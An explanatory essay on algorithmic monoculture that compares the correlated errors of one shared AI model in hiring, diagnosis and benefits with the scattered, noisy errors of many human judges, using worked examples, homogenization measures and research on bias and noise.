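# One Model's Systematic Errors and Many Human Judges' Scattered Mistakes: Which Are Worse?

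## What changes when one model replaces many human judges?

Many decisions about people require judgement, such as whether a patient has lupus, an applicant deserves an interview or a claimant qualifies for a benefit. Organisations used to spread these decisions over many human judges, each with their own training, habits and bad days. A growing number now use one AI model instead, or a few models from the same supplier. The model may make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, but it may make them about the same people every time, and those people may have something in common that its makers could have spotted beforehand. Philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists disagree about whether this is worse than a larger number of human mistakes scattered more or less at random. If it is, a further question is how many extra scattered mistakes would be worth accepting to avoid it.

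Algorithms are taking over from "idiosyncratic human judgment" in hiring, lending, medicine and criminal justice, according to Hedden and Raghavan (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Hiring has gone furthest. More than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They studied pymetrics, a company that has applicants play short online games and uses the results to predict whether they suit a post. Between December 2018 and December 2022, its models assessed about 3.4 million people for 156 employers. When many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models built from the same parts, the arrangement is usually called algorithmic monoculture.

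Evidence from medicine suggests that the model can be the better judge. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2026, reports results for MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to work through a patient's case. The test, described by Nori, Daswani and colleagues in *SDBench*, imitates a consultation. The system starts from a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to an answer. A second program supplies the results from the full case file (and makes up realistic ones where the file has none), and a third marks the answer on a five-point scale, with four or five counting as correct. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with textbooks and online references 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases,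 the scores were 80% and 47%. Without references, the physicians scored 22% on the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Microsoft tested the physicians individually, so the comparison leaves out the specialist team that a hospital might assemble for such a patient.

Those were simulations. Six months earlier, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center had run a series of experiments on an OpenAI model, including some with the records of real emergency patients, where they graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that the model matched and often outperformed doctors across the whole series.

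So the premise that a model may make far fewer mistakes is realistic. But a score of 83% doesn't show which patients make up the other 17%. They could be scattered at random or could largely be people with one kind of disease, and two systems with the same score can differ completely on this. Suppose every hospital in a region ran MAI-DxO. A misdiagnosed patient who went to another hospital for a second opinion might get the same wrong diagnosis, because the same system would be working on the same symptoms. A second physician might have caught the mistake, or might have made it too, since some cases are hard for everybody.

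### Some definitions

The *error rate* is the share of decisions that are wrong by the standard the decision-maker is meant to apply. MAI-DxO's error rate on the hard cases could be measured, at 17%, because each case had a known diagnosis. Hiring decisions rarely have a known right answer. The pymetrics models recommended against about 42% of applications, but nobody can calculate an error rate from that figure without knowing which of those applicants could have done the job.

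Errors are *independent* when one judge's mistake about a person doesn't make another judge more likely to make a mistake about that person. If a tired recruiter skims past a good CV, a recruiter at another firm is no more likely than usual to miss its merits. *Correlated* errors tend to fall on the same cases across judges or models. If two hospitals buy X-ray programs trained on the same archive of images, both programs may miss the same faint fractures. A *systematic* error recurs whenever the same kind of case comes up. If a picture classifier has learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, it will keep making mistakes on wolves photographed indoors.

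Agreement between judges does not prove that their errors are correlated, because two perfect judges would also agree about everyone. Bommasani and colleagues found that more pymetrics applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce. This establishes that the rejections were correlated, but their data do not show how many were mistakes.

A *foreseeable subgroup* is a group of people who share a characteristic known in advance to go with a higher error rate. For example, people with a strong regional accent are a foreseeable subgroup for a speech-recognition program if tests have already shown that it mishears them more often than other speakers.

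The remaining pair of terms comes from the ethics of rescue. An *identified victim* is a particular person known to be at high risk of harm before anyone makes the choice. A *statistical victim* is someone who will suffer harm but whom nobody can yet pick out, because the risk is spread over many people. In *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson gives the example of a trapped miner who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money would pay for safety works that cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point, saving almost one life on average. The trapped miner is an identified victim, while the miner whom the safety works would save is a statistical victim, whom nobody could identify even afterward.

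A member of a foreseeable subgroup fits neither description neatly. Anyone can tell beforehand that she belongs to the group and that its risk is high, but perhaps not whether she will be harmed. The definition of identified-person bias that Stefánsson takes from earlier work covers "persons and groups" at high risk, so it can include her. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the harm to her weighs more because people could foresee it, and the wording of the definition does not settle the question.

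### Three meanings of “systematic”

People who object that a model's errors are systematic may have quite different things in mind.

When one model replaces many judges, the same person may be rejected again and again. Hedden and Raghavan retell the story of Kyle Behm, a job applicant who was rejected repeatedly before he learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently detected his mental health condition and lowered his score for it. The story is troubling largely because the rejections were repeated, since he would have lost only one job if only one firm had used a bad test.

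They may instead mean that a single fault harms many people at once. This worry is about scale, and it would remain even if each person were harmed only once.

Or they may mean that someone could have predicted what kind of people would be harmed. These critics object that an organisation went ahead with a system although it knew, or could easily have found out, who its mistakes would mostly harm.

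Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose a clerk merges a man's credit file with a stranger's, and every bank in the country then refuses him a loan. He is the only person affected, and nobody could have predicted that it would be him. Or suppose a benefits office installs a faulty update, and for one day its software drops the last page of every claim. Thousands of people lose money they were owed, but they have only the date in common, and no other office has failed them. Finally, suppose a city's human recruiters are each, separately, a little worse at reading foreign diplomas than local ones. People with foreign diplomas are a foreseeable subgroup, but there is no shared fault to repair, and one who is rejected by one firm has the same chance at the next as any other applicant with a foreign diploma.

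A shared model tends to bring the three together because it computes its output from the file alone (leaving aside models with some randomness built in). If it makes a mistake on a file, it will repeat that mistake in every office that uses it. When human judges err independently, a different reader or a different day might have produced another result. With the model, everyone whose file has the same troublesome feature gets the same treatment, and if people can recognise that feature, such as a diploma or a gap between jobs, they can also describe the victims.

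The same property makes a model much easier to examine than a crowd of people. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 pymetrics applicants at random and had the company run them through 495 of its models, as if each person had applied for everything. Results came back for 939 of them because the company's infrastructure had changed. No researcher could have 495 human recruiters assess each of those 939 people. Hedden and Raghavan count this transparency as an advantage of monoculture, because discrimination is easier to find and remove when every outcome traces back to one algorithm. An organisation with a shared model also has less of an excuse for not knowing whom it fails.

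### The applicant example

A case with simple numbers helps distinguish these things. The numbers below and the choice of group are invented.

Suppose there are 10,000 job applicants, all of them qualified, so every rejection is an error. Of these, 1,000 belong to group G, people with long gaps in their careers, perhaps because of illness or years spent looking after children. Employers can screen the applicants in one of three ways.

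Under H, each employer has its own human screener. Every screener wrongly rejects 20% of applicants, whatever their group, and the screeners' errors are independent. Real screeners may well share prejudices, but H leaves these out so that the errors are purely scattered. Under M1, all employers share one model, which rejects 18% of G and 9.1% of everyone else. Under M2, all employers share a second model, which rejects 60% of G and 4.4% of everyone else. Each model always gives the same answer about the same applicant.

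| Arrangement | Wrong rejections in G (1,000 people) | Wrong rejections among the others (9,000 people) | All wrong rejections when each applicant is judged once |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: separate human screeners | 20% (200) | 20% (1,800) | 2,000 |
| M1: shared model | 18% (180) | 9.1% (819) | 999 |
| M2: shared model | 60% (600) | 4.4% (396) | 996 |

Both models have an error rate of almost exactly 10%, half the human rate. An employer who looked only at that figure would have no reason to prefer one model to the other.

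The two models affect applicants very differently. M1 lowers everyone's risk of wrongful rejection in a single decision, but the risk for people in G falls only from 20% to 18%, while the risk for everyone else falls by more than half. This creates a gap between the groups that was absent under H. M2 cuts the risk for people outside G to less than a quarter of what it was, but triples it for people in G. Compared with the human screeners, M2 wrongly rejects 1,404 fewer people outside G and 400 more inside it.

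M2's victims are easier to predict than M1's. Both models have a higher error rate for G than for other applicants. Under M1 the rate is about twice as high, but a person in G will probably still get through, and more than four in five of the people wrongly rejected are outside G. Under M2 a person in G will probably be rejected, and about 60% of all the errors fall on G, which is a tenth of the applicants.

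The applicant example also assumes that places are not capped. Each employer passes everyone its screener or model finds qualified, as an office does when it grants a benefit to all who meet the conditions. Hedden and Raghavan point out that the result differs when the number of jobs is fixed. If 90 firms each hire one person from a pool of 100, ten people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though which ten may change. They add that anyone who assumes a fixed pass mark and concludes that a variety of algorithms would get more people hired is also assuming more jobs. Because the example uses a pass mark, it fits entitlements, licences and first-stage screening better than the final choice among candidates for a single post. Screening with a pass mark is fairly common. In their analysis, Bommasani and colleagues treated any pymetrics score above 0.5 as a recommendation,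 however many other applicants had also cleared it.

How much a shared model matters to a person depends on how often that person is judged. Someone who claims a benefit normally gets one decision. If her claim is sound, her risk is the chance that this decision is wrong, which the percentages in the table show. Whether a second judge would repeat the mistake matters to her only if she appeals, and she doesn't get a second judge if the appeals office runs the same model on the same file.

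A job search works differently, because an applicant can try many employers and needs only one to say yes. Under H, a qualified person rejected by the first employer still has an 80% chance with the second, and the same chance with the third. Under M1 or M2, the second employer gives the same answer as the first.

Actual hiring lies somewhere between these extremes. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for any further application within 330 days, so two employers that share a model get the same score. But Bommasani and colleagues found that few people were assessed by the same model at two companies, because pymetrics usually trained a separate model for each client on that client's own staff. Its models assessed most applicants in the data only once, but assessed more than half a million repeatedly. In the applicant example, there is only one model, so a qualified person it rejects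 experiences systemic failure, which means that every decision-maker they encounter fails them, and sending more applications will not help.

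## How can fewer mistakes leave more people shut out?

Suppose all 10,000 people in the applicant example apply to the same ten employers. Under H, the human screeners have a 20% error rate and make 20,000 wrongful rejections in total. Models M1 and M2 each make about 10,000, so by that count they are twice as good.

Although H makes more mistakes, it leaves fewer qualified people with no offer at all. An applicant whom the shared model rejects once is rejected all ten times. Under H, she gets no offer only if ten separate screeners all misjudge her, and the chance of that is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Among 10,000 applicants, the expected number is 0.001, or about one person in every thousand runs of the whole exercise.

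| Arrangement | Wrongful rejections | People with at least one | People with ten out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: separate human screeners | 20,000 | 8,926 | 0.001 |
| M1: shared model | 9,990 | 999 | 999 |
| M2: shared model | 9,960 | 996 | 996 |

The human judges make more mistakes, but those mistakes are spread thinly across applicants. The average applicant under H gets two wrongful rejections and eight offers. Under either model, nine applicants in ten get ten offers and one gets none. Someone who needs only one job can still get it after two rejections out of ten, but not after ten. If each decision mattered separately, as when ten offices each owe a person a different payment, the total number of mistakes would be the better guide, and H would be the worst arrangement.

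### Measuring concentrated failure

The term "algorithmic monoculture" borrows from farming, where one disease can wipe out the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used it for a single shared algorithm, and Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended it to shared parts such as training data. This shared source of decisions is distinct from *outcome homogenization*, in which the same people get the same outcome from all decision-makers more often than they would if errors were independent. Managers with a common prejudice can homogenize outcomes without any software, and two programs with shared parts may still fail different people.

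Bommasani, Creel and their co-authors also proposed a way to measure it. For each person and each decision-maker, write 1 if the decision-maker fails that person and 0 if not. (A failure can be an error or, where nobody knows the right answer, simply a rejection.) Then multiply each person's numbers together. The product is 1 only if every decision-maker failed them, since a single success turns it into 0. The *systemic failure rate* is the average of these products over everybody:

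systemic failure rate = average over people of (F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₖ)

In the ten-employer case it is 0.0999 for M1, 0.0996 for M2 and about 0.0000001 for H.

This rate will be high wherever the decision-makers are simply bad at their jobs. To separate bad judgement from a tendency to fail the same people, the second measure divides it by the rate that independent errors would give, which is the product of the individual error rates:

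homogenization ratio = systemic failure rate ÷ (e₁ × e₂ × … × eₖ)

A ratio of 1 means that people fail at every employer as often as expected by chance, and H has a ratio of exactly 1. If two employers share M1, the ratio is 0.0999 ÷ 0.0999², or about 10. If ten employers share it, the ratio is about a billion.

The ratio is easy to misread because, when all employers share one model, it rises as the model gets better. If the model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the number of people shut out falls from 1,000 to 100, but the ratio for two employers rises from 10 to 100. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a figure that would draw attention to concentrated failures even in very accurate systems, and the ratio does that. But the systemic failure rate is the measure of how many people are shut out.

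Neither number distinguishes M1 from M2, because neither takes account of who the victims are. For that there is a version for groups. It multiplies together the error rates that the decision-makers have on each group, takes a weighted average across the groups, and divides by the same product as before. The weights can follow the size of each group (*average*), treat all groups alike however small they are (*uniform*), or fall entirely on the group with the highest systemic failure rate (*worst*). With two employers, the applicant example gives these results:

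| Arrangement | Individual ratio | Group ratio, average | Group ratio, uniform | Group ratio, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M1 | 10.0 | 1.07 | 2.04 | 3.25 |
| M2 | 10.0 | 3.80 | 18.2 | 36.3 |

M1 fails the same individuals repeatedly, but membership of G explains little of this, and a check that weighted groups by size would find almost nothing. Under M2, every group measure shows a problem, and the problem appears larger as G is given more weight. Choosing the weights therefore partly means deciding how much a small group should count.

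### If human errors go together

The figure of 0.001 people depends on the screeners' errors being independent, and real screeners may well misjudge the same applicants. Suppose instead that the chance of being misjudged varies by applicant, so that a person with a conventional CV might have a 2% chance and one with an odd career a 60% chance. The average across all applicants is still 20%, and each screener still decides separately, but an applicant who is hard for one screener to judge is now hard for all of them.

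A common way to model this is to draw the personal chances from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The number of rejections each person collects then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. It has two settings here: the average error rate, and the correlation between two screeners' errors about the same person, which runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With both at 0.2, the probability of ten wrongful rejections out of ten is

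0.8/4 × 1.8/5 × 2.8/6 × … × 9.8/13 ≈ 0.0019

Each fraction is the chance that someone rejected by every screener so far will be rejected again. It starts at 20%, rises to 36% after one rejection and reaches 75% after nine, because each rejection is further evidence that screeners tend to misjudge this person. Among 10,000 applicants, about 19 get ten rejections. The total number of wrongful rejections is still 20,000.

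| Correlation between screeners' errors | People whom all ten screeners reject |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 342 |
| 0.75 | about 1,010 |
| 1 | 2,000 |

A modest correlation between human errors therefore multiplies the number of people shut out by about 18,000, but the result is still only about one-fiftieth of the number under the shared models. A shared model would need an error rate of 0.19% to shut out as few as 19 people. On this curve, the humans would shut out as many people as M1 or M2 if their errors had a correlation of about 0.75. At higher correlations they would shut out more, because they make more mistakes than the models.

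The number of people shut out depends on more than the correlation, because almost every screener can misjudge the same small group even when the correlation is low. Suppose every screener rejects the same 476 applicants and the rest each face a 16% chance of rejection. The average error rate is again 20% and the correlation again 0.2, but 476 people are shut out instead of 19.

There is some evidence that separate employers make nearly independent decisions. Economists sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. When Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the callbacks as part of their pymetrics study, they found that about as many applicants heard from nobody as would be expected if the firms had decided independently. Rejections did cluster among pymetrics applicants, and 4% of those who applied for ten posts got no recommendation. But the economists had designed their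 fictitious applications to be equally appealing, which probably removed many of the oddities that would lead every screener to reject the same person.

### Do shared parts produce shared failures?

Most employers will not use exactly the same model, so the 2022 paper tested the *component-sharing hypothesis* that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people more often.

For the first test, the researchers used three datasets popular in fairness research: German credit records, US census surveys and records of American law students. From the census data, they trained models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. A person suffered systemic failure if all three predictions were wrong. They trained the three models either on the same sample of people or each on its own sample of the same size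 from the same population.

Sharing the data generally raised homogenization, though not for every type of model or every sample size. The error rates in the two conditions were almost identical, so a buyer who compared accuracy figures would have seen little difference. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratios stayed close to 1, so an audit by race would have missed most of it.

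*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains one way that models trained on shared data can make few mistakes and still shut people out. If a rare type of qualified applicant makes up one person in 1,000, a training sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. Every model trained on that sample then has no evidence that such people can do the job, and all the models may reject them while remaining very accurate overall. Retraining on the same sample doesn't help. If ten employers each gathered their own 1,000 people, the chance that all ten samples would miss the type is about one in 22,000. Other failures come from randomness in the training process, and in those cases retraining on the same data can produce a model that judges the person correctly.

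The second test concerned *foundation models*, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, and its results were mixed. In one experiment, one classifier detected earrings in photographs of celebrities and another detected necklaces. The researchers either trained both from scratch or built both on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. The pair trained from scratch shared the most failures, although under the hypothesis it should have shared the fewest. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that those classifiers had picked up peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others.

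The method of adaptation also affected homogenization. Classifiers that left CLIP unchanged and added a simple layer on top had more failures in common than classifiers that adjusted the whole model. Text classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa showed the same pattern. But a third method, which left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, led to about as much homogenization as adjusting all of them, so the number of shared parameters is a poor guide to homogenization.

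These were small models by present standards. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 newer ones and found that models with the same developer or basic architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. This supports the hypothesis, but accurate models also made similar mistakes when they shared neither. Employers who buy from different suppliers may therefore get less variety than they expect.

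### Employers can lose as well

So far the employers have come out ahead, since each makes half as many mistakes with a shared model. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that even this can fail when employers compete for the same people. (Raghavan is the same researcher who later defended monoculture with Hedden.)

In their model, two firms each hire one person from a common pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every customer the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from the same ranking, with any mistakes it contains. Its own evaluator would have given it a separate assessment of the remaining candidates.

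Under certain conditions, a fresh opinion is worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each of two firms does better by using, whatever the other does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if they both kept their human evaluators instead. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

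The first condition is that the top candidate on a list is better on average than the runner-up, even when an independent list of equal quality puts someone else first. The second is that a firm gains when a rival who chooses before it has a less accurate list. Some standard models of ranking errors satisfy both conditions, but in at least one other, sharing a list makes no difference. The losses in the worked examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the firms' hires were worth about 4% less, and with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire was 0.551 instead of 0.552. If the algorithm is far better than the humans, both firms end up better off.

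Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that when every firm picks its source of advice in its own interest, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of sources. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, cited earlier.) The proof divides the people whom firms would hire under the best arrangement into two groups. Some would already have gone to firms that chose earlier, and the rest would still be available. If the first group accounts for half the value or more, the actual hires include them and are worth at least half. Otherwise, most of the value lies in the second group. Firms could get that value by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement, and since none of them wants to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

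The proof assumes that each source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as advice becomes more biased, and it disappears with unlimited bias. This exception matters here because a model like M2 might well rank strong candidates from G below weaker ones from outside it.

A shared algorithm can also combine several opinions. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 1,000 candidates in which one shared algorithm averaged the estimates that separate firms would have made. It selected better candidates than the separate firms did, and the firms did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would pay to collect all those separate estimates just to combine them.

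### What if the number of jobs is fixed?

The ten-employer calculation does not limit hiring, so it does not address Hedden and Raghavan's objection that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model changes who is left out but not how many.

Peng and Garg (2023) analyzed this question for large markets in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. Each applicant has a true value that firms can only estimate, either with one shared score or with a separate score at each firm. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cutoff adjusts until all the jobs are filled. Separate scores give each applicant many chances to get a high score by luck, so the cutoff has to be high. It is lower when firms share a score, and the same number of people find work.

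Shared and separate scoring shut out different people. With many firms and separate scores, almost all the jobs go to the strongest applicants, because a strong applicant's best score nearly always beats a weak applicant's best score. With a shared score, a strong applicant who gets an unluckily low one stays out however many firms there are. This result assumes that very large scoring errors are rare. According to Hedden and Raghavan, the pair who found this result later showed that when such errors are common enough, separate scoring turns into a lottery.

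Applicants also benefit in some ways from a shared score. In this model, everyone who is hired gets their first choice of firm, because an offer from one firm means an offer from all. Applying to more firms gives no advantage, which helps people who can't afford to send many applications. Peng and Garg cite US college admissions figures showing that students who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

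Kim and colleagues simulated both situations, using real CVs and job descriptions. When each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, even with 20 firms using randomly chosen language models. If the firms had picked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have been left out. When each firm instead had one job to fill, a single shared model gave successful applicants jobs they liked better, but it was worse at picking the people human raters had scored highest. Both results fit Peng and Garg's predictions. However, the firms hired best when they used the newest model from each developer, even though those models' judgements were more alike than those of models picked at random, so accuracy can outweigh variety.

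So the objection is right about the numbers, as long as employers fill all their posts. If the ten employers in the applicant example have 5,000 jobs in total and choose at random among the people who pass, 5,000 people go without a job under every arrangement. Under H, everyone has a 50% chance of a job. Under M2, 996 people have no chance and everyone else has about 56%, so 22% of G find work, compared with 53% of the others. Under M1, 46% of G and 50% of the others find work, but 999 people still have no chance.

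Sometimes the number of people hired changes too. If the employers had 9,500 jobs and refused to lower their pass mark, either model would leave about 500 jobs unfilled. Hedden and Raghavan also mention that firms pursuing the same few candidates might fail to hire anyone.

Suppose the 5,000 jobs last a year, after which everybody applies again. Under H, with fresh judgements each time, about 310 people would still not have had a job after five years. Under M1 or M2, the number would be about 1,150 if neither the model nor the files changed. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work, and that separate employers who judged well might also keep choosing the same people. For someone in G, much depends on whether she can change what lowers her chances under the model, since she can take a course but a gap in her career will still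 be on her CV next year.

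## Are human mistakes random and independent?

Arrangement H assumes that screeners' errors are independent, but real judges have habits. Some habits are personal, so people who know a judge may be able to predict her mistakes, even though they are unrelated to her colleagues' mistakes. Other habits are common to most people in the job, so someone misjudged by one judge is likely to be misjudged by the next. H describes human judgement fairly well only if personal habits cause most of the mistakes.

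### Bias and noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book *Noise*, compare judges to teams at a shooting range. A team whose shots cluster in one spot away from the bull's-eye is biased, and a team whose shots land all over the target is noisy. *Bias* is the average error, and *noise* is the variation of errors around that average. A simple equation connects them:

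mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Each judge's error is the bias plus a personal deviation. Squaring this gives the bias squared, the deviation squared and a cross term, which averages to zero across all the judges because their deviations sum to zero. Bias and noise therefore count equally towards total error. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that he suspected noise was often the larger of the two.

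Scattered errors in separate cases add up, although people tend to assume they balance out. Noise "doesn't cancel itself out", as LSE's *Book Review* (2022) puts it. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives the example of two underwriters, one of whom might set an annual premium at $9,500 and the other at $16,700. If the right price is halfway between, at $13,100, the average error is zero, but the insurer undercharges one customer by $3,600 and may lose another by asking $3,600 too much. Errors do cancel when several people judge the same case and someone averages their answers. If 16 underwriters with independent errors priced one policy, the noise in their average would be a quarter of the noise in a single quote, though any bias they shared would remain.

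The equation also works for yes-or-no decisions if a wrongful rejection counts as an error of 1 and a correct acceptance as 0. Under H, each applicant has a 20% chance of rejection, so her average error is 0.2 and the bias squared is 0.04. Her mean squared error is 0.2, which leaves 0.16 for noise. Under a shared model there is no noise, because its answers never vary. Averaged over all 10,000 applicants, the figures are:

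| Arrangement | Mean squared error | Bias² | Noise² |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: independent screeners | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Human screeners whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| M1 or M2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The bias column is also the chance that two screeners will both wrongly reject the same applicant. Compared with H, either model halves the total error but more than doubles the bias part. An employer who wants accurate decisions has good reason to prefer a model, but an applicant hoping for a second chance has reason to look at the bias column.

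### How much do judges disagree?

Noise is easier to measure than bias because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Someone looking at the back of a shooting target can see how widely the shots are scattered, but not how close they are to the bull's-eye. In a *noise audit*, an organisation gives the same realistic case to many employees who do the same job and compares their answers.

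Kahneman ran such an audit at an insurance company, where about 50 underwriters priced the same cases, according to Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). Executives had expected two underwriters' premiums to differ by about 10% of their average. The audit found a difference of about 55%, as when one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another quotes $16,700. When an investment firm ran a similar test, two analysts' valuations of the same company differed by 44% on average, Sibony reported in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. Criminal judges disagree on a similar scale. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, cite a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

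Some of the widest recorded gaps between judges are in US immigration courts. TRAC, a nonpartisan research project that publishes data on the courts, covered six years of decisions up to August 2025 in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). In San Francisco, one judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. In New York, the extremes were 92.4% and 2.6%. TRAC had already found a wide gap in 2007, when it reported that New York judges' denial rates ran from 9.5% to 91.6%.

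But judges don't all hear the same kinds of cases. A judge's figures are affected by the applicants' nationalities, the share who have lawyers and the share in detention, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). An older study, *Refugee Roulette*, avoided this problem by using cases that the courts had assigned at random. Kahneman and colleagues report that one judge in the study admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. If those two judges had similar caseloads, they would have disagreed about at least 83% of claims. If each claim also has a right answer, at least one of the judges must have been wrong more than 40% of the time.

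These studies show that human judges make many mistakes, but not that the mistakes are independent. When two judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but a noise audit can't detect when they agree and are both wrong.

### Who gets which judge?

Sibony and Sunstein distinguish three sources of noise. *Level noise* arises because some judges are harsher than others overall. *Pattern noise* arises because judges rank cases differently. For example, a generally tough judge may be lenient on certain offences, and a generally lenient one may be severe when the victim was vulnerable. *Occasion noise* is variation within one judge, who may decide the same case differently when she is tired. This variation can be large. When software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their answers differed by 71% on average.

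The source of the noise determines what a rejected person can do. If the judge was tired, a new hearing before the same judge might go better. If the judge is always harsh, or always harsh on cases like hers, she needs a different judge.

To an asylum seeker, consistent differences between judges may look like chance. Suppose she is equally likely to get a judge who admits 5% of applicants or one who admits 88%. Before the court assigns her case, she has a 46.5% chance of being admitted and no way to predict the result, even if each judge is perfectly consistent. Once she is assigned the harsh judge, her chance is 5%, and the other judge's leniency does not offset that.

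Suppose instead that two of the ten employers in the applicant example reject everybody and the other eight accept everybody. The error rate is still 20%, but each applicant gets eight offers. Now suppose that ten caseworkers with the same habits work in a benefits office that permanently assigns each claimant to one caseworker. If 10,000 people have sound claims, 2,000 of them get nothing. That is twice as many as either model would refuse, even though the caseworkers are as accurate as the employers.

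Kahneman and his co-authors define noise as *unwanted* variability, and they have in mind an organisation that wants its decisions to be consistent. That seems right for a court or a benefits office. But ten rival employers aren't trying to be consistent with one another, and an applicant who needs only one of them to say yes benefits from their disagreement.

### Biases that judges share

Judges who disagree about individual cases can still be biased in the same direction. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide whether a defendant must await trial in jail. The researchers couldn't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but because the courts assign judges almost at random, they could estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants. About two-thirds of the gap in release rates came from judges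 treating equally risky defendants differently, and the rest came from differences in risk. The size of this disparity varied considerably among judges, but 87% of them released white defendants at a higher rate than equally risky Black defendants, according to Stone Center's *Measuring racial discrimination in bail decisions*. A Black defendant assigned to a different judge would probably have faced the same bias, perhaps in a milder form.

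Hiring has a similar pattern. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs, usually eight to each, in an experiment that the pymetrics researchers later reanalysed. The applications went out in pairs, one with a distinctively white name and one with a distinctively Black name, and a computer assigned the other details at random. Within 30 days, employers responded to about 25% of the applications with white names and 23% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the contact rate for Black names.

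Firms varied widely around that average. The most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the least discriminatory fifth for under 5%. Kline and colleagues identified 23 of the 108 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, with one expected false positive. However, the data were consistent with every firm favouring white names at least slightly. Men and women had equal contact rates overall because some firms favoured men, others favoured women, and these biases offset each other. The offset doesn't help a man whom a clothing chain rejected for his sex, but he can apply elsewhere.

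Suppose ten employers wrongly reject 60% of group G on average, the same rate as M2. They could reach that average in different ways. Five might reject everyone in G while the other five reject 20%. All ten might reject 60%, each making its own independent mistakes. Or all ten might use M2. The table gives the expected number of people in G, out of 1,000, who get no offer.

| Employers | Apply to all ten | Apply to two at random | Apply to the two least biased |
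|---|---|---|---|
| Five reject everyone in G, five reject 20% | 0.3 | 342 | 40 |
| All ten reject 60% independently | 6 | 360 | 360 |
| All ten use M2 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

When bias varies between firms, an applicant can avoid much of it by applying widely or by knowing where to apply. If all the firms are equally biased, choosing between them doesn't help her, but applying to more of them still does. As Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2022, companies with the same bias against a group may still reject different members of it. Under M2 they reject the same members, so neither strategy works.

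The middle column shows that people who can make only two applications, and who don't know which firms to avoid, gain almost nothing from differences between firms. Job seekers often lack that knowledge. Kline and colleagues suggest that people can guess which industries prefer men or women and look elsewhere, but that racial bias may be harder to spot because it can stem from a firm's internal recruiting practices. Partly for this reason, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded 97 of the firms. In the basic version of their grades, the average gap in contact rates was 24% at the firms with the worst grade and 3% at those with the best. Industry accounted for about half of the variation in both race and gender gaps. The estimated racial gap averaged 4 percentage points at car dealers and related businesses but only 1 point at banks and lenders, which is little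 help to a mechanic who can't easily work for a bank instead.

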